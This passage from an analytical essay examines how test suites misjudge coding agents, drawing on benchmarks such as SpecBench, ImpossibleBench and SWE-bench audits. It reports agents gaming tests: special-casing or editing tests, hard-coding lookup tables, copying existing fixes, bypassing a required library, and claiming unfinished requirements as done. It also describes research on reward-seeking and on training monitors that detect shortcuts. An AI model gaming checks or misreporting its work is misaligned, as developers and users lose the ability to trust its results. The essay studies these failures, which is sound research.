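To test whether a reviewer can find such problems, the researchers prepared 12 sound packages of programs, specifications and proofs, and 12 defective versions. Some defects weakened the condition the result had to meet, and one added a rule that bypassed faulty code and supplied the right answer. The proof checker accepted all 24 packages. An AI auditor, which checked whether each proof fitted its task, accepted all 12 sound packages and found all 12 defects. The researchers had to rerun two audits that initially returned no report. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small and the researchers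 planted the defects themselves.

Mathematicians face the same translation problem. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes a comparison between OpenAI's written proof about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow and a version in Lean, a system that checks proofs mechanically. In one place the Lean version needed a stronger assumption and so established a weaker result. The Lean code therefore had not checked the proof as written, though the comparison did not show that the written proof was wrong.

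A sound proof therefore closes the evaluation gap but leaves the other two open. Closing that gap is still valuable because a proof can rule out faults like the one that appeared in 3 of 675 million reads. Liu and colleagues conclude that richer testing may not be enough for such rare faults, and programmers have already proved properties of real systems such as the seL4 operating-system kernel. But the key-value store that recomputed values would still have satisfied a proof that it returns the right bytes for every value the benchmark can generate.

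### How far the comparison with simulation holds

The comparison works best for the model gap. Engineers can check M against records of the world, much as they check a simulated speed against a measured one. For example, every value in Liu and colleagues' main workload is 100 bytes long, while 24.5% of the values in the traffic from Meta are empty and many others are seven bytes or shorter. Anyone using the main workload to predict performance at Meta can measure that difference and correct it.

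Easterbrook calls validation "always subjective" because people can disagree about what is true of the world. This seems too strong for domain assumptions. Engineers can test by experiment whether an aircraft's wheels turn on a wet runway, even if thinking to do so takes judgement.

Test results are often harder to extrapolate for software than for physical systems. Engineers who test a rocket nozzle at several pressures can fit a line through the errors and cautiously extend it to other pressures. One of the data stores that Liu and colleagues' agents wrote drops data when it has to search more than 64 places in a table. It works perfectly up to that limit, so tests below it would show no trend towards failure. Physical systems can change behaviour abruptly too, but programmers create such thresholds routinely. Users and attackers also adapt to software, whereas a falling object does not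 react to the program that predicts its speed.

The comparison is much weaker for the requirement gap. If two laboratories disagree about a landing speed, they can check their instruments and repeat the drop, but no instrument measures intent. Developers can ask people what they want. Once they write the answer down, though, it becomes part of R, and they still have to ask whether R is right. The V&V 20 standard includes a term for measurement uncertainty, but nobody knows how to calculate it for a client who hasn't decided what they want.

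Intent also changes when people see results. Easterbrook notes that a user who sees an early prototype usually thinks of new things for it to do. Krentsel and colleagues imagine a company that lets an agent process refunds. The company does not realise that it wants human approval until the agent pays out its first four-figure sum. It had not yet formed that preference when it gave its earlier instructions, so the instructions did not misstate it. *A core ontology for requirements* calls Zave and Jackson's scheme incomplete for a related reason. People communicate beliefs, desires, intentions and evaluations to engineers, and the scheme does not cover all of these.

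Simulation also depends on intent, because somebody has to decide what a model is for and how large an error is acceptable. But that decision often comes down to a few quantities and tolerances, and people can then measure whether the model meets them. For most software, people also have to decide what counts as correct behaviour in a great many situations. Developers can show people particular behaviours and record which ones they accept, but those verdicts are evidence only about the cases people have seen and the views they held at the time.

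### Whether anyone can certify that the gaps are closed

Krentsel and colleagues argue that for software in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that either outer gap is closed. For the requirement gap, someone would have to show that R allows exactly the behaviour the responsible people would accept in every relevant situation. Those people can't put everything they want into words, haven't thought about some of the situations, and have too many situations to go through. A program that predicts their verdicts doesn't solve the problem, because it could match every recorded verdict and still get the next one wrong.

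The model gap is hard to assess because nobody can find out what M omits by reasoning only from M. Engineers can add detail, but the larger model has the same problem. They can run the program in the real world instead, but some conditions, such as a large outage or a security breach, are too expensive or dangerous to test. Others do not exist yet, because workloads, hardware and attackers change.

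This is close to what Oreskes and colleagues argued about groundwater models, and Rykiel's reply applies here too. The argument rules out a general guarantee, but it does not establish that the gaps are large or often cause harm. Engineers can't certify that they have thought of every load on a bridge either, and people still have good reasons to drive across it. Krentsel and colleagues themselves aim to keep narrowing the gaps, partly by revising requirements after deployment.

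They acknowledge that the argument has much less force for closed tasks. Their example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers x and y and outputs (x + y) mod 256. It has only 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible inputs, so a tester can try them all and needs no proof. If only the output matters, R states the intent exactly and M contains every relevant condition, so all three gaps are closed for that property. If power consumption or overheating also matters, R and M have to grow, and new gaps can open.

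Many coding tasks lie between the adder and a live database. A sorting function is close to the adder because it has a clear purpose and needs few assumptions about the world. Speeding up an existing program is easier to check than writing a new system, because the agent can compare its version with the old one, which reflects many decisions about unusual cases that nobody put in the requirements. However, the old program may have its own faults, and the comparison covers only the inputs tested. If no test stores a 4 MB value, nobody has checked whether the faster version still handles one.

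## What happens when passing tests is the goal

A developer who checks a finished program with imperfect tests will sometimes accept bad code. If the developer also uses those tests to train an agent, training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever passed, including code that should have failed.

### What wrong verdicts teach

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times and writes three correct patches. The tests reject one correct patch because it lacks a function name that wasn't in the instructions, and they accept one wrong patch. Three of the eight attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.375. The method described earlier subtracts this average from each reward, so the wrong patch that passed gets +0.625, the same as the two correct patches that passed. The correct patch that failed gets −0.375, as do the four wrong patches that failed.

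False failures also make false passes more influential. If the tests require a name that nobody could guess, every honest attempt fails. Suppose one attempt in eight passes by finding the name in the published fix. It receives +0.875 and the seven honest attempts receive −0.125 each, so the agent can learn nothing from this task except to look for the answer.

Training can even spread habits that the tests don't check. Suppose 46 of 100 patches pass, and 30 of those 46 contain extra error handling, while only 20 of the 54 failing patches do. Half of all patches have this habit, but 65% of the passing ones do, so training makes it more common even if it didn't help any patch to pass. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Its simplest form is

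Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z records whether an attempt has the trait, w is the weight that selection gives the attempt, and a bar marks an average. If selection kept only the passing patches, w would be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The covariance here would be 0.30 − 0.46 × 0.50 = 0.07, and dividing by 0.46 gives a rise of 0.15, from 50% to 65%. Real training moves in smaller steps. Soubki and colleagues found that their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during reinforcement learning.

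### How a pass rate can rise without better code

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, and 40 are correct and pass the tests. If 6 of the 60 wrong patches also pass, the pass rate is 46%, and 87% of the passing patches are correct. Now suppose training teaches the agent to write wrong patches that pass, so that 30 of the 60 pass. The pass rate rises 24 percentage points to 70%, but the agent solves no more tasks than before, and only 57% of the passing patches are correct.

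If c is the share of patches that are correct, all correct patches pass, and f is the share of wrong patches that pass, then

pass rate = c + f(1 − c)

share of passes that are correct = c / (c + f(1 − c))

If an agent really improved, with c rising to 67% and f staying at 10%, its pass rate would also be 70%, but about 95% of its passes would be correct. The pass rate alone can't distinguish this agent from the one that learned to get wrong patches past the tests.

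The example is extreme because it holds the number of correct patches fixed. If training increased correct and incorrect passing patches by the same proportion, 87% of passes would still be correct. The share falls only if incorrect passing patches increase faster than correct ones. This could happen if one shortcut works on many tasks while each correct fix has to be worked out separately.

The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, judges reward signals by three criteria in *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026). Scalability is whether developers can produce the signal cheaply enough for training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent the signal reflects. Robustness is how accurate it remains on varied inputs and as the agent gets better at earning reward. In the example, the 6 wrong patches that pass at the start are a problem of faithfulness, and the rise to 30 is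 a problem of robustness.

The paper rates tests as scalable and relatively robust, but finds they cover only "a thin layer of intent". AI judges can cover more of it, but stronger agents learn to exploit them, and human experts can't review as many attempts as training requires. Faithfulness covers both the evaluation gap and the requirement gap, which need different fixes.

### When correct work fails

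The Qwen Team turns GitHub pull requests into training tasks automatically. Its system keeps a set of tests only if they fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. This filter catches broken tests, but not tests for things the instructions didn't ask for. In some tasks, the tests required the output to reproduce a typo from the original project. In others, the instructions referred to a private Slack discussion that the agent couldn't read.

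To filter out such tasks, the team built an AI judge that reads the instructions, explores the code and runs commands to decide whether the instructions are clear enough and whether the tests match them. The team compared the judge's answers with human labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. With access to the original repair, the judge scored 91 on clarity and 81 on the match between tests and instructions. The match is harder to assess because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests cover.

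Tasks that an earlier Qwen model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it solved often. A developer who collects unsolved tasks because they look difficult may therefore be collecting broken ones. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and left them about the same on SWE-bench Verified. All three benchmarks also use tests to score code, so these gains don't show that the code improved in ways tests can't measure.

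Agents don't always accept a false failure. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the instructions. In one version, they changed a single expected result, for example from 2 to 3. In the other, they kept the original test and added a second one with a different expected result for the same input. They told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass meant that the agent had disobeyed.

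OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. The second figure is more worrying because an agent might mistake a single changed result for a late correction to the instructions, but ordinary code can't return two different results for the same input. To pass both tests, an agent has to interfere with them or write code that behaves specially for them. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of small programming puzzles with one changed result.

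These rates are for models from 2025, and they depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest ones. The strictest wording was less effective with o3, another OpenAI model, which still passed 33%.

### When shortcuts pass

A test suite checks the code an agent leaves behind, not how the agent produced it. The Qwen Team reviewed records of its agents' work and found that about 60% of all attempts passed. In 4.3% of attempts, the agent retrieved an existing solution, and 72% of those passed. After the team had closed several known loopholes, attempts that interfered with the tests or the scoring passed less often than average. These comparisons don't measure how much a shortcut helps, because agents may try shortcuts mainly on tasks they can't otherwise solve.

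The team then added a monitor to training. It records each attempt's commands, network use and edits, and checks them for patterns that suggest a shortcut. If it finds one, the training algorithm lowers the reward for that behaviour. An AI reviewer regularly examines new attempts, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and adds new kinds of shortcut to the list.

| Average over three SWE-bench variants | Without monitor | With monitor |
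|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed but triggered the monitor ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Total passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Share of passes that were clean | 58% | 99% |

With the monitor, the pass rate fell by almost eight points while the clean rate rose by twenty, so a leaderboard that counts only passes would have ranked the monitored agent lower. The training curves show that without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising late in training while the clean rate fell sharply.

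The 0.56% figure probably overstates the success, because the team used the same monitor to train the agent and to score it, which is like validating a simulation against the data used to calibrate it. An agent could learn to avoid the listed patterns and take unlisted shortcuts instead, so a separate monitor or a human audit would be a stronger test.

Code labeled "hacked" can still be correct. A fix copied from the original project usually is, and a user with a known bug might be glad that the agent found the fix. But rewarding that pass in training teaches the agent to look for existing answers, which won't help with bugs that nobody has fixed.

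Selecting programs by their test scores can favor shortcuts even when no model is being trained. The agent that wrote the lookup-table "compiler" in *SpecBench* worked inside a search program that compared successive versions and built on the most promising ones. An earlier version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program selected the lookup table over the real compiler because the lookup table passed more of the visible tests.

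### When incomplete work passes

Such deliberate exploits were rare in *SpecBench*. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One task was to write a SQL database. The visible tests checked features one at a time, such as joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. The hidden tests combined these features, as the specification said users would.

One agent built a database with separate code for each feature. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. When a query joined an employees table to a departments table and then grouped the result by department, the grouping code didn't recognise the columns that came from the join. This is an evaluation gap, because the database passed the visible tests but broke the written requirements.

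*SpecBench* calls the difference between the visible and hidden pass rates the "reward hacking gap". The name is misleading for a case like the database, which the paper doesn't regard as deliberate. The gap measures how much the visible tests overstate compliance with the specification, but it is weak evidence of how often agents cheat.

The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, but 100 points on tasks with solutions over 25,000 lines. One likely reason is that the number of feature combinations grows faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. The paper estimates that the 90th-percentile gap grows by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code length, but length predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21).

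An agent can also pass every test and leave out what the client asked for. In *Building to the Test* (June 2026), Microsoft researchers gave agents a working data table written with React, a toolkit for web interfaces. The agents had to recreate it in another toolkit, Angular, as a library that other programmers could reuse. The researchers used 222 hidden tests that clicked through the table's functions in a browser. A library doesn't run by itself, so the tests ran on a demo page that was supposed to use the library.

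The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them and see each test's name and result, but the instructions warned that the tests were a development aid and not the goal. The third removed this warning and some other guidance. Two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, made three attempts under each condition, for 18 runs in total.

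The researchers then checked the code to find demos that used their own versions of the functions for selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns or moving around the table with the keyboard, instead of the library's.

| Agent | No access to tests | Tests with warning | Tests without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | 165–189 | 222 in every run | 222 in every run |
| Claude Opus 4.7: runs that bypassed the library | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
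| GPT-5.5: tests passed | 148–173 | 161–222 | 221–222 |
| GPT-5.5: runs that bypassed the library | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The score of 161 came from a run where the agent never used the tests. The other eleven runs with access to the tests all scored 221 or 222, and seven of them bypassed the library for at least one function. One GPT-5.5 run had no library, only a single 1,758-line file, and still scored 221. The agent's final message listed standalone table components among the finished work.

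To check the audit, the researchers replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing (a no-op ablation). In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed after the library's resizing code was replaced, so that code had not contributed to the score. The same change broke 12 of the 29 tests in a Claude run that had also scored 222 overall.

The paper doesn't call this reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and a correct library would pass all of them. That is a narrow use of the term. The instructions asked for reusable parts and ruled out a "monolithic" demo, so a high score without a working library defeats the purpose of the score, whatever the agent's motive.

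With two agents, one task and three runs in each cell, the experiment can't establish how common the behaviour is. The third condition also changed several instructions at once, so the missing warning alone may not explain its results. The experiment used agents that had already finished training, so it doesn't show whether test-based rewards caused the behaviour.

Access to the hidden tests also helped a lot. In runs without it, every library lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours, while four Claude runs with access passed all 222 tests and used the library throughout. But Claude wrote no test files of its own in any run with access, including those four, whereas it wrote 10 or 11 in each run without access.

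### Learning to please the grader

Training may also teach an agent to think about the grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward seeking from reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. A reward-seeking agent works out what will earn reward and acts accordingly, which may lead it to do exactly what its designers intended. For example, an agent might consider hard-coding the expected test results, predict that a grader would notice, and write proper code instead.

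Ordinary tests can't identify such an agent, because it behaves well whenever it expects the grader to reward good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and memos in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is the difference

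R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

where R is how often the model uses style f. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the difference is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative difference. The documents have to set the two parties against each other because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The researchers tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and on short Python tasks it identified the right one each time.

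They then applied it to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during a training run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap thus grew from 16 points to 78. It also tended to grow across 14 coding evaluations, though not evenly.

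The researchers also measured versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit tests. Their average shift in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This suggests that a model rewarded for false passes can learn more than the particular shortcuts that passed.

These results may not apply to every model that learns from tests. The o3 versions had no safety training, so they were not the model that the public used. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This was one course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result.

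*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader checks can earn reward on every kind of task, while a trick specific to one kind earns reward only on that kind. In this model, reward-seeking can come to dominate if the tasks are varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This offers a way to test such arguments.

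Adding tests may not solve this problem, because a capable reward-seeker will try to pass those too. Its model of the environment includes whether a grader is present. If an agent writes careful code because it expects a check, its test results are weak evidence of what it will do when nobody checks.

### The case for test-based rewards

Test suites remain attractive because a developer can run the same suite on thousands of attempts at little expense, and anyone with the code can rerun it and dispute the result. The alternatives have weaknesses too. The Qwen Team found, for instance, that having AI judges assess web pages without operating them encouraged agents to write ever longer code.

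Specific repairs can also reduce many of the faults in test-based rewards. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a faulty task for a person. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's rate of improper passes from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated improper passes but lowered the agents' scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write code that treated the tests as special cases.

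Better tests sometimes help too. *SpecBench* added visible tests that combined features, and the gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points. The paper suggests that richer tests help if the agent already has the ability and lacks only the signal.

Using a more capable agent can make a patch that passes the same tests more likely to be correct. If 80 of 100 patches are correct and the tests still accept one wrong patch in ten, only 2 wrong patches pass and 98% of passes are correct, compared with 87% when 40 patches are correct. *SpecBench* offers some support for this, since stronger models had smaller gaps. The Qwen Team expects an opposite effect, because stronger agents also find new shortcuts, and argues that developers must keep improving their graders as agents improve.

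Both effects can occur at once, and developers can't tell from the pass rate on the training tests which is larger. They can get a better idea by keeping some tests out of training and comparing the pass rates on the two sets as training proceeds. The held-out tests remain an independent check only while nobody uses their results to choose the next version of the agent.

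## How test scores compare with fuller judgements of the work

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which patches go into its code. Their reviews are a useful check on test scores because maintainers can reject a patch for reasons no test covers.

### Whether maintainers would merge passing patches

In a study from March 2026, four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. The patches addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and came from five models, the oldest of which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an agent had written a patch. They decided whether to merge each patch or request changes, and gave their main reason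 for any rejection.

They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. The researchers treated that rate as the baseline for good work and divided each model's merge rate by it, so a merge rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%.

Merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automated test scores after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it. These figures imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests, and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore turned down about six in ten passing patches, or four in ten after the adjustment. The researchers put this share at "roughly half".

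The baseline acceptance rate comes from only 47 patches, and the study's error margins leave out the resulting uncertainty. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. The finding that tests overstated the merge rate is well supported, but the exact figure of 24 points is not.

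Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed:

- The patch did not fix the reported problem or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

If a patch passes the tests but fails to fix the problem or breaks another feature, the tests have an evaluation gap. Poor code usually indicates a requirement gap, because the issue describes the repair but not the project's standards for readable code, which maintainers still expect a patch to meet. The study can't show a model gap because nobody ran the patches in actual use.

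The reasons patches failed differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due only to poor code and fewer to failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker there than Anthropic's models.

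The researchers don't conclude that agents can't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and revise the patch. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. Over that period, merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this trend was weak and largely disappeared when the researchers counted only models that were the best available when released.

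No direct replication with 2026 agents seems to have appeared. The closest follow-up is *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the developer of the coding agent Devin. Open-source maintainers write its criteria for mergeable code, and a patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These scores are weighted averages over many criteria, not the share of patches a maintainer would merge, so they can't show whether the 24-point gap has shrunk.

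*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) similarly counts a patch as successful only if it passes every hidden test and meets a standard of engineering quality. Such criteria narrow the requirement gap but may still omit something a maintainer would notice in a real review.

### Why approval is not observation in use

A maintainer's approval is closer to validation than a passing test is, because the maintainer compares the patch with what the project needs, including needs nobody wrote down. For example, a maintainer may know that other programs rely on behaviour the patch would change, even though no test or document mentions it.

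But a maintainer's approval is still a prediction, because the maintainer reads the change and judges how it will work without seeing it run on users' computers with their data. An approved patch can fail after release because a customer's files are much larger than anyone expected, and a patch rejected for its style might have fixed the bug for every user.

Maintainers' predictions also vary. The projects had merged all 47 human-written patches, yet the maintainers in the study turned down about a third of them. They rated these patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so much of the disagreement was about the last improvements needed before merging. If a maintainer's verdict served as the measured value in a V&V 20 comparison, this disagreement would be part of the measurement uncertainty.

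### When tests reject good work

Tests also sometimes reject correct solutions, as OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro showed. The percentages from the two audits are easy to misread because they refer to different sets of tasks.

| Audit | Full set | Tasks that people reviewed | Faulty tasks | Share of reviewed tasks | Share of full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |
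| SWE-Bench Pro, agents with a researcher | 731 public tasks | 286 that an automated filter flagged | 200 | 69.9% | 27.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineers | 731 public tasks | The same 286 | 249 | 87.1% | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, a figure between the last two results. The estimate could be too low, because the engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

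In SWE-bench Verified, 49 of the 82 faulty tasks had tests that required a particular implementation, 26 had tests for functions that the description did not mention, and 7 had other faults. One task came from a pull request that fixed three bugs in `nthroot_mod`, a function for modular arithmetic. The developers wanted all three fixed, but the task description covers only one. Because of this requirement gap, agents often fix that bug correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

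A test that requires an arbitrary function name is wrong, because the name is not in the written requirements and users have no reason to want it. Such a test doesn't fit any of the three gaps.

The SWE-Bench Pro audit also found evaluation gaps, where tests covered so little of a feature that incomplete work could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the full set, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

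The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, 80.3%, is about 587 of the 731 tasks. The agent-assisted review classed 200 tasks as broken, which leaves 531. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these passes could be due to weak tests, and others to lucky guesses about hidden requirements.

Memorisation is another possible explanation, though OpenAI found less evidence of it in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorised the parameter from a later release of the software.

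The maintainers in the March study found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. They looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The two results are compatible because OpenAI asked whether a task's tests would reject correct solutions, while the maintainers judged particular patches, and a patch that fails a faulty test can still be wrong. OpenAI also chose problems that a capable model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely, and the maintainers' 31 patches were not a random sample.

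False passes and false failures can cancel out in a score. Suppose 60 of 100 patches are correct, and the tests reject 12 of those and accept 12 of the 40 wrong ones. The pass rate is 60%, the same as the share of correct patches, but one passing patch in five is wrong. A developer who installs the passing patches or trains an agent on them needs the individual verdicts to be right as well as the total.

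### Success on examples and failure on new cases

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much can be learned about a program by trying it on a few examples. The researchers asked coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs and one that extracts data from websites. In each of ten "Creation" tasks, the coding agent received written requirements and two example cases. It could submit versions and see how they scored on the examples. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six new cases, which an AI judge scored out of 100, giving partial credit.

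In 11 of the 50 runs, the coding agent ended with a score of at least 90 on the examples. The agents it delivered in those runs averaged 9.9 on the new cases, compared with 11.2 across all 50 runs, so scoring that high on the examples did not predict better results on the new cases.

This is an evaluation gap because the written requirements cover what the new cases test, but the two examples check only a small part of those requirements. In one of the 11 runs, the coding agent wrote its program to fit the two examples.

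Besides overfitting to the examples, the scores were low because many of the delivered agents did not run properly. Of the 270 attempts at new cases that the researchers traced, 157 failed a basic validity check and scored zero, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. An AI review of the code did not predict these failures well. Excluding the weakest model's work, programs with an overall score of zero got 44.2 for their code, and the others got 45.8.

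In five further tasks, the goal was to improve an agent that already worked. The example cases and the new ones for these tasks came from the same pool, so differences in what they covered should matter less. The changes raised scores by an average of 13.1 points on the examples but only 1.8 on the new cases. Some of this gap is luck, because the procedure kept whichever version had scored best on the examples.

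More examples did not reliably help. In a small experiment with three runs per condition, providing two examples instead of none raised the score on new cases from 0 to 34.3 for PDF translation and from 4.2 to 33.5 for making slides. With four examples, PDF translation scored 33.2 and making slides scored 15.2. Wang and colleagues also rebuilt all ten Creation tasks with more time per case and stricter instructions. The agents then did better, but the gap was still large, with averages of 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the new cases.

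Results from single runs need caution, since one model's three attempts at the same task scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. The main comparison also left out some of the strongest models of late 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Most tests passed, few assignments finished

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark of 101 assignments, each of which places an agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a brief handover note and has to find the remaining requirements by searching workplace records and asking colleagues. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

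*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) counts an assignment as complete only if all of its hidden tests pass. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra completed 8 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7. The assignments are large, with reference solutions that add an average of nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files.

All-or-nothing scoring alone could produce a gap of this size. If an assignment had six independent requirements and the agent met each with a probability of 63%, it would meet all six only 0.63⁶ = 6% of the time. Both figures summarise the same test results, which include the faults, so the low completion rate is no evidence that the tests overstate the quality of the work.

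When GPT-6 Astra was given the complete requirements at the start, its test score rose from 63% to nearly 79%, but the number of assignments it completed stayed at 8. In the six-requirement example, the same improvement would raise the completion rate from 6% to 24%, or about 25 assignments. That calculation assumes that failures are independent. One possible explanation for the difference is that most assignments contained at least one part that the agent couldn't manage even with full instructions.

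GPT-6 Astra originally failed 37% of the tests. In this experiment, a requirement gap (missing information about what the company wanted) accounts for about 16 of those percentage points. The other 21 are mostly ordinary defects, assuming the tests are sound.

Claude Opus 5.5 showed both problems. It usually asked the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. It never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. Even so, 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement involved a requirement the agent already knew.

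The agent also reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of these (31%) failed their tests, which shows a gap in its own checking.

Xuan's benchmark may also have a model gap. Cornelißen notes that another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays the colleagues, and that the researchers did not examine whether real colleagues would answer differently. A real colleague might point out a misunderstanding without being asked, or might be even harder to get an answer from.

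Partial and complete success rates also differ widely on other benchmarks. Faisal (2026) reports in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* that coding agents averaged 78.1% on Stripe's benchmark of payment integrations, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

But strict scoring doesn't always lead to low scores. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes a test of simulated office work in which an agent succeeds only if it carries out every duty of a nine-hour day and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 69.6% of the days, although 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. The work isn't programming, so the result can't be compared directly with the 8% figure for coding assignments, but it shows that an agent can often finish a long list of duties without a serious mistake.

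*sudo L7* (2026), which examines whether coding agents can work like senior engineers, calculates both a partial and a strict score. The partial score gives credit weighted by severity, while the strict score, used for the leaderboard, counts an attempt only if it meets every essential criterion. The partial score is more useful to a developer who plans to finish the agent's work, since code that meets most of the requirements may save days. The strict score is more relevant if nobody will check or complete the work, because a payment system that handles nine kinds of transaction correctly but charges customers twice for the tenth is not ready for use.

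## What agents' own tests miss and what an independent tester adds

Coding agents usually test their work before reporting it finished. The same agent writes the code, chooses the test inputs and decides what the right answers are, so a misunderstanding of the task can affect all three.

### When code and tests share a mistake

Suppose the specification for the falling-object program gives heights in feet and asks for speeds in metres per second. The agent misreads a height of 100 feet as 100 metres, so its program returns 44.3 m/s. When it writes a test, it works out the expected speed from the same misreading and gets 44.3 again. The test passes, but the correct answer is 24.5 m/s, because 100 feet is 30.5 metres. More tests based on the same misreading would pass too.

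*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) reports cases like this in finite element analysis, which calculates how a structure deforms by dividing it into small pieces. The researchers gave 15 models 17 programming tasks, and also tested six of the models as agents that could run and revise their code. In 249 of the agents' runs, the submitted program failed the benchmark's independent checks. AI judges then classified the weaknesses in the agent's own testing in each of these runs, and could assign more than one to a run.

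| Weakness | Share of the 249 failed runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate coverage | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a 3D program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape |
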